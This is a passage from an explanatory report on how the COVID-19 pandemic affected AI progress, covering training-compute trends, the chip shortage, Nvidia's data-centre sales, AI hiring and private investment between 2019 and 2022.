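| Regular-scale models | 4.5 months | 4.2 months |

Growth in the large-scale models slowed sharply, although the earlier period had only seven of them. The later period includes more than two years before the lockdowns, so the pandemic can explain the difference only if growth was still fast in 2018 and 2019. Lyzhov's chart suggests it had already slowed by then. Growth in regular-scale models, which smaller companies and universities could also afford, did not slow. Sevilla and colleagues list several possible causes of the large-scale slowdown, including the chip shortage, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, limited budgets, and companies keeping their models secret.

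Epoch AI's 2024 analysis has three times as many compute estimates as its previous one and dates the slowdown more directly. It estimates that growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018, to 4.2x a year. The interval for that date (80% according to the text, 90% according to an appendix) runs from October 2016 to August 2019, ending about four months before the first reported cases of COVID-19.

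The estimates depend on which systems are included and whether the fitted line can jump as well as bend. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into playing simulated games. The best date for the bend is January 2018 with or without them, but including them lowers the later growth to 3.3x a year. If the line can jump and the two systems are left out, the best date is August 2018, but the interval extends to June 2020. This is the only version of the frontier fit whose interval reaches the pandemic, and it does so only at its end.

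Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers before 2018 used far less compute than was available, so they could scale up quickly by using more of the chips in existing clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. T5, Meena and GPT-3 were all above that level.

The slowdown in compute growth among language models is the strongest candidate for a pandemic effect. Epoch AI tracked the ten language models with the most training compute at each point since June 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind all six models in the table. Growth in these models' compute slowed to about 5x a year around June 2020. But the 90% interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021, so the slowdown could have started almost a year before the first lockdown or well after vaccination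 began.

Epoch AI attributes the slowdown to language models catching up with the frontier, the largest models of any kind. Language models started out much smaller than the largest game-playing and image models, so for a while companies could increase their training compute faster than the frontier was growing. Language models reached the frontier with GPT-3, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as companies could build larger clusters and fund larger runs. If this is right, their growth should have slowed to about the frontier's rate, and it did. A slowdown caused by the pandemic should also have eased as offices reopened and supply recovered, but growth stayed near 5x a year until the data end in May 2024.

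The catch-up explanation therefore fits better, but the pandemic could also have had a smaller effect. Estimates of that effect depend on how fast training compute would have grown without the pandemic. Using only models released before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 6.9x a year for frontier models and 3.2x for a wider set of notable ones. Projecting from GPT-3 at those rates gives about 7 × 10²⁵ or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the time GPT-4 came out. GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about a third of the higher projection and two and a half times the lower one. The higher projection is probably too high, because its growth rate includes the rapid growth before 2018.

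### Growth after the pandemic

More recent data show little sign of either lasting damage or a rebound. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Two more years of data have hardly changed the 2024 estimate. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

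In a separate analysis, Epoch AI split the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a run grew by about 1.7x a year, the length of runs by 1.5x and the speed of each chip by 1.4x. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the growth came from longer runs. A company that could not get new chips in 2021 could still train a larger model by running its old ones for more weeks, although this would delay the result and keep the chips from other work.

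Spending on training also grew. Cottier and colleagues estimate the cost of a training run from the energy it used and the value its hardware lost during the run. By this measure, the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4x a year from 2016 to 2023, and GPT-4 cost about $40 million. The recession therefore does not seem to have constrained frontier training budgets for long. But this growth rate is also a single trend fitted to eight years, so it might not show a few months of cautious spending in 2020.

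### Did AI systems improve more slowly?

AI progress ultimately means better systems, not just more compute. The clearest advance of 2020 was in biology. In CASP, a contest held every two years, researchers test methods for predicting protein shapes on proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 14th contest, held over the summer of 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins it scored 87, compared with below 60 for the first AlphaFold in 2018.

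DeepMind had begun work on AlphaFold 2 well before the pandemic, so its success shows mainly that a team could finish a major project during lockdown. The model also needed little compute compared with those in the table, only a few weeks on a modest number of chips, so the advance would not show up in a trend based on compute alone.

Language models improved quickly too. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020, introduced MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing gives 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, Gopher 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, a rise of almost 24 percentage points in less than two years. Because the test was new, there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare this with.

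Forecasts offer another standard of comparison. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts that he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They predicted the best results on four tests by the end of June 2022:

| Test | Forecast | Best result by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
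| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was faster than forecast on three of the four tests, and on mathematics it exceeded the forecast by a factor of four. It was slower than forecast only on the test that used altered images, which measures how reliable a system is when someone tries to make it fail.

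These results are evidence against a collapse in progress, but they are weaker evidence against a pandemic slowdown than they seem. The forecasters already knew about the pandemic, so they were not predicting what would have happened without it. They may have underestimated the field. They also lacked information that DeepMind had. Gopher, which would beat their MMLU forecast for June 2022, had finished training eight months before Steinhardt published the forecast.

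A single measure of ability that covered the years before and after 2020 would be a better test, but the available ones start too late. The index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which combines many tests, goes back only to March 2022. OpenAI's published curve of how well its models predict text begins with GPT-3.5, a 2022 successor to GPT-3.

### Better algorithms

AI systems can also improve without more compute when researchers find better methods. This *algorithmic progress* is usually measured as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company could get the same result with about a third of the compute it needed a year earlier. The uncertainty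 range is wide, from five to 14 months, and the estimate averages over the whole period, so it cannot show whether the pandemic slowed the search for better methods.

Individual advances show that researchers kept looking for more efficient ways to train models. The Switch Transformer of October 2020 uses only a small part of the model for each token, and Patterson and colleagues credit this design with making training up to seven times as fast on the same hardware. DeepMind gave Chinchilla a quarter as many parameters as Gopher but trained it on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used nearly the same compute and scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. Models in the table that used similar amounts of compute can therefore differ considerably in ability.

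This weakens compute as a proxy more in some periods than in others. In 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale. The balance seems to have shifted more recently. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. He adds that outside estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. Companies usually keep such figures from their competitors, according to IT之家's report on the disclosure, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

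Kaplan's correction concerns recent Claude models, but GPT-4's compute is also an outside estimate, and the growth rate for the pandemic years depends heavily on it. If GPT-4 had used half the compute that Epoch AI estimates, training compute would have grown by about 3.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 instead of 4.4x.

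## Did the chip shortage hold AI back?

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 delayed some AI projects and raised hardware prices for people who bought in small quantities, but the largest laboratories kept getting advanced chips in growing numbers. Carmakers suffered far more, because cars mostly use older chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, more than tripled its data-centre sales in two years even though it could not meet all the demand.

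### How the shortage developed

When lockdowns began, carmakers expected people to buy fewer cars. Their suppliers cut chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to other industries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production*. Electronics firms could use it at once because people working and studying at home were buying laptops, tablets and game consoles. Attinasi, De Stefani and colleagues (2021), in *The semiconductor shortage and its implication for euro area trade*, found that chip sales to the car industry collapsed worldwide in the second quarter of 2020, but that demand for electronics more than made up for the loss. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had too little capacity left to serve carmakers.

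Chipmakers could not expand quickly because a new factory takes years to build and the existing ones were nearly full. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* puts factory use at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, which is very high for equipment that needs regular maintenance. For the chips that buyers highlighted, median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply had not kept up.

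Waiting times therefore grew. AIwire's *Shortage of Chips Hurts AI, But Problems Go Deeper* cites an analyst's estimate that the delay between order and delivery rose from about 13 weeks at the end of 2020 to 22 weeks in the third quarter of 2021. The delay was 32 weeks for the small control chips used in cars. Long waits give buyers a reason to order more than they need, which lengthens the waits further. The White House's *When the Chips Are Down* (2021) mentions such hoarding as a reason for the government to collect and share data on supply.

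Buyers also ran down their stocks. In 2019 they typically held 40 days' supply of the chips that later became hardest to get, and by 2021 they held less than five. With so little in reserve, a closure of two or three weeks at an Asian chip factory could stop an assembly line in the United States. In 2021, a winter storm shut factories in Texas, a fire damaged a plant in Japan, drought threatened the water supply of Taiwan's chipmakers, and COVID-19 outbreaks closed plants in Southeast Asia. The trade war between the United States and China made the shortage worse. Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

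### How much of the shortage did the pandemic cause?

*The Strategic Importance of Legacy Chips*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that surging demand and the car industry's habit of keeping little stock contributed more to the chip shortage than pandemic disruptions to supply chains. But the pandemic also caused the surge in demand for home electronics and led carmakers to cancel their contracts. Any comparison with a world without COVID-19 should count both as effects of the pandemic.

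Other causes of the shortage did not come from the pandemic. In February 2020, the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering warned that demand for the equipment used to make older chips was close to exceeding supply. Electric cars and 5G phones were already increasing demand for chips. The storm, the fire and the drought would have happened anyway, though they would have done less damage if buyers had still held 40 days of stock. Without the pandemic, there would probably have been a milder shortage, mainly of older chips.

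### Older chips and AI chips

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (nm), using smaller numbers for newer processes. The U.S. Department of Commerce found the worst shortages among chips made with older processes, including the 40 to 250 nm control chips used in cars and medical devices.

The main chip for training AI models at the time was Nvidia's A100, introduced in May 2020. It is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for video games that also suits the math used in machine learning. The Taiwanese company TSMC made it on a 7 nm process, using different production lines from those for most car chips. A carmaker's order for 180 nm chips therefore did not displace an order for A100s.

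This also limited how much politicians could harm AI by favouring carmakers. In January 2021 Germany's economy minister contacted his Taiwanese counterpart about the car industry's shortage, and some in the industry wanted governments to tell chipmakers to prioritise car orders, according to ITIF's *Short-Term Chip Shortages Don't Merit Government Intervention* (2021). Chipmakers could not have met such a demand by simply switching their 7 nm lines to older designs.

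AI chips competed more directly for factory capacity with the processors in the new PlayStation and Xbox and in many laptops, which TSMC also made on its 7 nm lines. AI chips also needed some of the same scarce materials as other chips, such as the substrates that connect a chip to its circuit board.

### Signs that AI developers were short of chips

In December 2020 Ian Buck, who ran Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said it would take several months to catch up with demand for the A100 chip (TechPowerUp, 2020). This is good evidence of a shortage, since Buck had no reason to exaggerate it. But the A100 had been on sale for only seven months, and popular new chips are often scarce at first, so the pandemic may not have been the main cause.

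By March 2021, people who rented GPUs from cloud companies were also waiting. Datanami's *The Chip Shortage Seems To Be Impacting AI Workloads in the Cloud* (2021) quotes Anand Joshi, an analyst at the research firm GigaOm, who had heard many users complain that their jobs now had to queue, when they had once found GPUs sitting idle. Joshi thought cloud companies couldn't get new GPUs as fast as they wanted, but he had no direct knowledge of their plans. Google and Amazon did not comment.

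AIwire's article includes the same quotation from Joshi, and Sevilla and colleagues cite it as their anecdotal evidence that the shortage was affecting AI training. The three accounts therefore rely on one analyst, and none of them gives the length of the queues.

*AI and Compute*, a CSET report by Lohn and Musser (2022), found that Amazon's prices for cloud GPUs had not changed since at least 2017, nor had Google's since at least 2019. When a seller keeps its prices fixed, a shortage makes customers wait longer instead of raising prices. Steady prices are therefore compatible with Joshi's account but do not confirm it.

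Prices for consumer graphics cards did rise. In Germany and Austria, they reached up to three times the list price in 2021, according to a survey that Sevilla and colleagues cite. But these prices indicate little about the supply of chips for large training runs, because gamers and cryptocurrency miners were competing for the cards, and Samsung made Nvidia's newest ones on a different process from the one used for the A100. The higher prices did matter to students and small research groups who trained models on such cards.

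Companies trying to compete with Nvidia also had trouble. Joshi counted around 100 start-ups designing AI chips and said factories were telling some of the smaller ones to wait.

### Nvidia's record sales

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more reassuring in February 2021. He told investors that the company as a whole was short of supply, but that data-centre customers who worked closely with Nvidia and planned ahead should not be. Huang had an interest in sounding reassuring, and the remark came only two months after Buck's. Nvidia's revenue is better evidence because it reflects what customers received.

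| Twelve months to | Data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | $2.98 billion | 2% |
| January 2021 | $6.70 billion | 124% |
| January 2021, without Mellanox | about $5.0 billion | about 69% |
| January 2022 | $10.61 billion | 58% |

In April 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networking equipment, and began including its sales in Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2021), a filing with the American markets regulator, puts Mellanox at 10% of that year's total revenue of $16.68 billion, or about $1.67 billion. Subtracting all of this from data-centre revenue leaves growth of roughly 69%. The 58% figure for the year to January 2022, from RCR Wireless' *Nvidia reports record Q4, FY21 revenue on strong data center growth*, slightly overstates the growth of the older business because it includes a full year of Mellanox sales.

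Even with these corrections, sales grew far faster than in the year before the pandemic. Revenue is an inexact measure of training compute because it also includes chips for running finished models and for work unrelated to AI. But sales probably would not have grown this fast if the supply of AI chips had been severely cut.

A mild limit on supply would not show up as a drop in a chip company's sales. Suppose a company sells 100 chips one year. The next year its customers want 220, but it can make only 170. Its sales rise by 70%, and its customers still go without 50 chips. Nvidia was in this position in the spring of 2021, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected demand to exceed supply for much of the year and sales to keep growing, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia expects GPU shortage to continue 'for much of this year'*.

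Such a limit may have held back sales in the quarter when Buck spoke. Sales of data-centre computing products grew by a double-digit percentage from the previous quarter, but the newer quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. The extra week alone would add about 8%, so weekly sales may have grown only a little.

Unmet demand is also a poor measure of how much a crisis slowed progress. In the example, customers might have wanted only 130 chips that year without the crisis, and the company might have been able to make them all. If so, the crisis led to customers receiving 40 more chips. Nvidia reported that its data-centre business had benefited from people working, learning and playing at home. The pandemic may therefore have increased the number of AI chips in use while also making them harder to get.

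### Who stood at the front of the queue

TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia was giving data-centre customers priority over gamers. Huang's advice to plan ahead favoured data-centre customers that could commit to large orders many months in advance. In the quarter to January 2022, Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud companies more than doubled from a year earlier, while its total data-centre revenue rose by 71%.

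Some chipmakers wrote this preference into their terms. Microchip, which supplies carmakers among others, began to favour buyers who ordered 12 months ahead and gave up the right to cancel. Before the shortage, customers could usually cancel with 90 days' notice. Few start-ups or university departments can make such a commitment.

Nvidia had to reserve supplies because it designs chips but pays other companies to make them. Its outstanding commitments to buy inventory rose from $1.16 billion in January 2020 to $2.54 billion a year later.

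### Did the shortage slow the largest training runs?

Sevilla and colleagues propose four possible causes for the slower growth in the compute of large-scale models between 2016 and 2022. Lohn and Musser discuss three of them, though they focus mostly on whether growth could continue.

| Possible cause | Sevilla and colleagues | Lohn and Musser |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | The shortage raised GPU prices and made the A100 hard to get | A single model would eventually need more chips than exist |
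| Cost | Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing | A model on the earlier trend would have cost over $450 million by the end of 2021 |
| Engineering | Splitting a model across many chips needs specialist teams | Data passing between thousands of chips causes traffic jams |
| Secrecy | Companies may not publish their largest models | Not discussed |

The shortage is the only cause on this list that began in 2020. Epoch AI's best estimate is that the slowdown started in 2018. Lohn and Musser thought the earlier trend had more or less held until GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, before chips ran short, so the shortage could have prolonged the slowdown but probably did not start it. The other causes were already present. For example, Megatron-Turing NLG was so large that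 each copy took up 280 GPUs, and engineers had been struggling with such problems since before the pandemic. Secrecy certainly played some part too, as DeepMind's year-long delay in publishing Gopher shows.

The growth in computing power used to train the largest AI models was bound to slow soon, even without the pandemic or the chip shortage. Lohn and Musser extended OpenAI's trend, in which this computing power doubled every 3.4 months, and compared it with the number of AI chips in the world's data centres. By the end of 2025, training one model would have required all of those chips for three years. If their estimate of the number of chips were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only about a year, because demand would grow tenfold in 11 months. By the same arithmetic, a shortage that halved the world's supply would have brought the limit forward by 3.4 months.

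They also estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters, over 500 times as many as GPT-3, would take 83,000 GPUs for a year, or only 0.2% of the 35 million AI chips that they calculated reached data centres annually. The 35 million is far too high, so the 0.2% doesn't rule out a binding shortage. It includes 28 million Nvidia chips, which assumes that data centres took the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue. They acknowledge that this overstates the total, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $10.61 billion, so 28 million chips would have cost less than $400 each, when an A100 cost roughly $10,000. At that price, the same revenue would cover about a million chips, and 83,000 would be 8% of them.

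Actual training runs used far fewer than a million GPUs. Megatron-Turing NLG, for example, used 4,480. A laboratory near the front of the queue could get that many even while thousands of other customers waited. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, using about half the compute that Lohn and Musser had expected a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 to need.

### Large laboratories, universities and start-ups

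Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) is the clearest first-hand account of how the shortage affected a large laboratory. Meta decided in early 2020 to build a new cluster of chips for AI research, but the pandemic and a lack of capacity at chip factories made it difficult to get GPUs, optical parts and even construction materials. The team worked entirely remotely and had a functioning cluster after about a year and a half. By January 2022 it contained 6,080 A100 GPUs, and Meta expected to have all 16,000 in place by the middle of the year.

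Meta (2023) announced the completed cluster in May 2023, almost a year after that target. It gave no reason for the later date, and the shortage is only one possible cause. In the meantime, its researchers had the first 6,080 A100s and an older cluster of 22,000 less powerful GPUs. Meta trained its LLaMA language model on 2,048 A100s in 21 days, using about 1.8 times the compute of GPT-3. A third of the first 6,080 A100s was therefore enough for a larger training run than GPT-3's, and the delay mainly affected Meta's plans for still larger models.

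There is much less evidence about universities. Academic groups often work with fixed grants and consumer graphics cards, and when the price of a card triples, the same grant buys a third as many. Groups that rented GPUs faced the queues that Joshi described. Growth in the regular-scale models that Sevilla and colleagues tracked did not slow, which suggests that smaller developers were not badly hurt. But that trend averages over many years and includes only well-known systems, so it could easily miss a year in which students ran fewer experiments.

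Some outsiders avoided the wait for chips by partnering with companies that had them. EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, trained a language model with 20 billion parameters on A100s belonging to CoreWeave, a small cloud company. CoreWeave announced the model in February 2022 and called it the largest publicly available language model (CoreWeave, 2022). Such partnerships helped a few well-connected groups, but an ordinary university department could not count on one.

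Start-ups that designed their own AI chips were probably hurt most, since they had nothing to sell until a factory made those chips. TSMC was making 7 nm chips for SambaNova, a start-up that investors valued at over $5 billion, while factories told smaller companies to wait. If these delays weakened Nvidia's future competitors, they could have made AI chips scarcer or more expensive later, but no study has measured this.

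Priority access no longer guarantees enough chips. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a GPU shortage that affected even Nvidia's own research teams.

### The political response

The shortage helped persuade governments to subsidise chip factories, although the American plan was older. The CHIPS for America Act was already before Congress by October 2020, according to a Congressional Research Service report. The bill's supporters worried about China's ambitions and the decline of American manufacturing. Most carmakers had not yet run short of chips at that point.

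The shortage made the bill more urgent. In June 2021 the government published a review of chip supply chains as part of a 100-day study of critical goods (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force*, 2021). The same month, the Senate approved $52 billion for the industry. The House of Representatives had not approved the money by January 2022, according to Fortune (2022), although the heads of nearly 60 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet, had urged it to act. President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, when the shortage was already easing.

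Private companies had moved faster. The chip industry expected to invest close to $150 billion in 2021 and more in 2022, after never spending more than $115 billion in a year. Some of this investment was a response to demand the pandemic had created, so the crisis may have increased the supply of chips in later years.

The benefit to AI depends on which factories the money paid for. The Act's subsidies went partly to the most advanced chips and partly to older types, suppliers and packaging plants. *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor Industry* (Singh, Sargent and Sutter, 2023) suggests Congress might want to examine this division. TSMC announced an advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024 with support from the Act. Intel announced a $20 billion investment in Ohio in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025, but has postponed it to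 2030 or later.

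## What happened to AI hiring, investment and migration?

American employers advertised fewer AI jobs in 2020 than in 2019, but the increase in 2021 more than made up for the drop. Private investment in AI grew in both pandemic years and fell only in 2022, as interest rates rose. Some companies cut AI research to save money, though well-known researchers from the most prominent group that closed went on to OpenAI and Google. Limits on migration may have done damage that took longer to appear, because a foreign student who stayed away in the autumn of 2020 would have finished a doctorate in about 2025.

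### Job postings and hiring rates

In its 2021 report, Stanford HAI counted 325,724 American AI job postings in 2019 and 300,999 in 2020, a fall of 7.6%. (The report gives 8.2%, which is the difference divided by the 2020 figure.) The data came from Burning Glass, a firm that collected advertisements from more than 45,000 websites and removed duplicates. AI jobs also became a smaller share of all American postings for the first time in six years, so a general slump in hiring cannot explain the whole fall.

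The share of AI postings did not fall in any of the other five countries that Burning Glass covered. LinkedIn measures hires rather than postings. Its AI hiring rate is the number of members with AI skills or AI jobs who start with a new employer in a given month, divided by all members in the country. In 2020 the rate averaged 2.2 times its 2016 level across 14 countries, and it rose in all of them that year.

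The LinkedIn rate counts moves between employers but not departures. A researcher who lost a job in May 2020 and started another in September would have raised the rate. It also rises when more people list AI skills on their profiles, whether or not employers have created new jobs.

Stanford HAI suggested two reasons for the fall in American AI hiring, the pandemic and a more mature market. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helps to oversee the AI Index, favoured the second. In Stanford HAI's *How Has COVID Affected the AI Economy?* (2021), he called the slowdown surprising and suggested that hiring for a new technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, growing rapidly and then levelling off. The United States, with its large base of AI workers, would be further along the curve than other countries.

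The 2021 postings fit this explanation poorly. The state-by-state figures in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) add up to about 404,000 AI job postings, 34% more than in 2020 and 24% more than in 2019. A maturing market should level off, but US postings fell in 2020 and then grew by a third. Singapore doesn't fit the S-curve well either. AI jobs made up a larger share of postings there than in the US (2.33% and 0.90% in 2021), so growth should have slowed there first, but Singapore's share kept rising in 2020.

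The pandemic is the better explanation of the dip, but it reached all six countries and only the American share fell. One possible reason is that the other five governments subsidised wages on a large scale to keep people in their jobs, while the United States relied more on unemployment benefits. If American AI postings had grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2021, there would have been about 363,000 in 2020, and the actual number was 17% lower. This estimate assumes that 2021 was a normal year, so the shortfall was smaller if the recovery pushed that year's postings above trend.

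American demand kept growing in 2022, when the AI share of postings rose from 1.7% to 1.9%, averaged across industries, according to Stanford HAI's 2023 edition. These shares are not comparable with the 0.90% above, because the data supplier had changed how it identified AI jobs. Stanford HAI also reported that AI's share of all American postings fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, a sharper relative drop than the fall in the number of postings in 2020.

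Later editions of the AI Index also seem to show AI hiring peaking around 2020 in many countries, but they use a different measure. The relative AI hiring index compares AI hiring with all hiring, so it can rise even when AI hiring falls. If AI hiring falls by 10% while all hiring falls by 20%, the ratio between them rises by 12.5%. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) show in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* that readers can't tell from such an index alone which of the two quantities changed, because its publishers withhold the underlying counts. Across 27 European countries, they found that the median index value was 3.43 in 2020 and −1.31 in 2021. AI hiring may have slowed in 2021, or other hiring may have recovered.

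### Research groups that closed

On 18 May 2020, the ride-hailing company Uber announced that it would close AI Labs, a research group it had created in 2016. It also announced 3,000 layoffs, which together with 3,700 earlier that month cut its workforce by a quarter. Its rides business had shrunk by 80% in April. But Abril (2020) reported in *Uber's new plan* that Uber had lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and was planning to cut costs before the pandemic. One analyst thought the crisis had given Uber another reason to make cuts that it arguably needed anyway. The pandemic may therefore have only brought the closure forward.

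AI Labs had grown out of Geometric Intelligence, a 15-person start-up that Uber bought in 2016. Its staff included the researchers Zoubin Ghahramani and Jeff Clune (Fortune, 2016). Kenneth Stanley, another of the start-up's founders, joined OpenAI in June 2020 to lead a team working on algorithms that keep producing new inventions. Ghahramani, Uber's chief scientist, left in September to join the leadership of Google Brain, then one of Google's main AI research groups. *Ex-Uber AI Chief Scientist Zoubin Ghahramani Joins Google Brain Leadership Team* (Yuan, 2020) reports that Clune had moved to OpenAI "earlier this year", which could mean before AI Labs closed. Clune later also advised DeepMind.

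In these cases, the researchers stayed in the field and moved to laboratories with more money for computing. If anything, this could have helped the leading laboratories. But famous scientists are the easiest to trace and the quickest to find new jobs, so little can be inferred from their careers about the junior researchers and engineers who worked with them. Each move also meant abandoned projects and months spent settling in. And if OpenAI would otherwise have hired somebody else in June 2020, the field still lost one research job, even though Stanley stayed in it.

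Uber also gave up its self-driving unit, which had lost $499 million in 2019. Aurora, a start-up that develops self-driving trucks, acquired the unit and continued its work. The $400 million deal gave Uber a large stake in Aurora.

### Investment in 2020

Total corporate investment in AI rose 40% in 2020, to $67.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI's 2021 report, but this figure is a poor guide to research funding. Most of it was mergers and acquisitions, which more than doubled, and an acquisition pays a company's previous owners and need not fund new research. The report attributes the increase to consolidation while the pandemic was hurting small businesses. But it names two large acquisitions, Nvidia's of Mellanox and Capgemini's of the engineering firm Altran, that the companies had agreed to in 2019, before the pandemic.

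Private investment in start-ups is a better guide. It grew by 9.3% in 2020 to just over $40 billion, after growing by 5.7% in 2019. The kinds of companies receiving the money also changed, and investment in AI for drug discovery rose to $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times its 2019 level. Brynjolfsson attributed this partly to the pandemic (Kahn, 2021, *Money is pouring in to A.I.-assisted drug discovery*).

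Investment in drug discovery therefore grew by over $10 billion in a year when the total grew by less than $4 billion. By these figures, investment in all other AI start-ups fell by about a fifth. Online education and games also attracted much more money, so investment in the rest fell even more steeply. This pattern looks more like Hwang's reshuffled agenda than Hwang's "spring".

Later revisions make the size of that fall uncertain. NetBase Quid, which supplies the data, keeps adding companies to its database, and by 2023 it had raised its estimate of 2020 private investment by about half. The table uses the revised data from Stanford HAI's 2023 edition.

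| Year | All corporate investment in AI | Private investment in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $95.6 billion | $55.1 billion |
| 2020 | $146.7 billion | $61.6 billion |
| 2021 | $276.1 billion | $125.4 billion |
| 2022 | $189.6 billion | $91.9 billion |

In the revised data, private investment grew by 12% in 2020 instead of 9.3%, so the main result still holds. The first published figure for 2021, $93.5 billion, also understated investment, but it too was more than double the previous year's figure. Very large deals contributed to this growth, with 15 investments of at least $500 million in 2021, compared with four in 2020.

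### Did fewer start-ups get funding?

Early reports consistently found that investors were giving more money to fewer companies. Stanford HAI's 2021 report found that the number of newly funded AI companies had fallen for the third year in a row. Brynjolfsson tentatively suggested that the industry was consolidating as it matured. The 2022 edition raised the minimum investment for inclusion from $400,000 to $1.5 million and still found a decline.

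Newer data reverse this finding. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reprints the counts from the 2025 edition of the AI Index:

| Newly funded AI companies | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 edition | 1,051 | 762 | 746 | not yet counted |
| 2025 edition | 1,198 | 1,406 | 1,876 | 1,601 |

A likely reason for the difference is that databases are slow to add small, recent deals, so the latest years look worse than they were. The threshold does not explain it, because Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), which uses the current version of the series, also gives $1.5 million. The number of companies receiving their first funding probably rose by 17% in 2020, so there was no shortage of new start-ups to attribute to the pandemic.

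### Cheap money and online demand

Low interest rates helped AI companies because of how investors value distant profits. They ask how much money they would need today to end up with the same amount:

value today = profit / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the annual interest rate and n is the number of years until the profit arrives. At a rate of 1%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $91 today. At 5% it is worth $61, a third less. The same rise in rates takes only about 4% off the value of a profit due next year. A cut in rates therefore makes a young AI company more attractive compared with, say, a supermarket chain. It also lowers the return on safe bonds, which pushes pension funds and other large investors towards riskier assets such as venture capital.

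Public rescue spending mostly reached technology firms through their customers. Payments to households and loans to businesses kept people buying while much of the economy was shut, and they did much of that buying online. Companies also had practical reasons to spend more on AI. Kahn lists remote work, disrupted supply chains, the jump in e-commerce and the need to run factories with fewer people on site.

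This demand mattered because the largest technology companies funded much of the research from their own revenue. Alphabet, which owned Google Brain and DeepMind, increased its revenue by 13% in 2020 and 41% in 2021. OpenAI had secured $1 billion from Microsoft in July 2019, so it did not have to look for its main funding during the first lockdowns. Uber's researchers were in a worse position because the company's main product required people to leave home.

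### What followed when rates rose

Private investment in AI fell by 26.7% in 2022, the first annual fall in a decade. The number of deals fell by only 12%, so most of the decline came from a drop in the average deal size. Investment was still about 50% higher than in 2020.

Higher American interest rates probably explain part of the fall, but investment fell by 35.5% in the United States and by 41.3% in China, even though China's central bank was cutting rates that year. Lockdowns and the government's campaign against large technology companies were hurting Chinese start-ups, though many of them also depended on American investors.

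AI jobs suffered less than other technology jobs. Tech Brew's *What businesses can learn from this year's Stanford AI Index* (2023) noted that AI hiring was growing while many companies were freezing recruitment and laying people off. The chief economist of the job site ZipRecruiter said in January 2023 that technology companies still planned to hire heavily in AI. Some young laboratories also raised large sums during the downturn. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $580 million in 2022.

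In the revised data, private investment in AI companies grew by 28% in 2019. Had it kept growing at that rate, it would have totaled about $275 billion from 2020 to 2022. The actual total was $279 billion. A trend based on a single year is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 2021 boom roughly made up for the weaker years on either side of it. Looking only at 2021 would give the impression that the crisis had greatly helped AI funding.

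### Corporate use of AI

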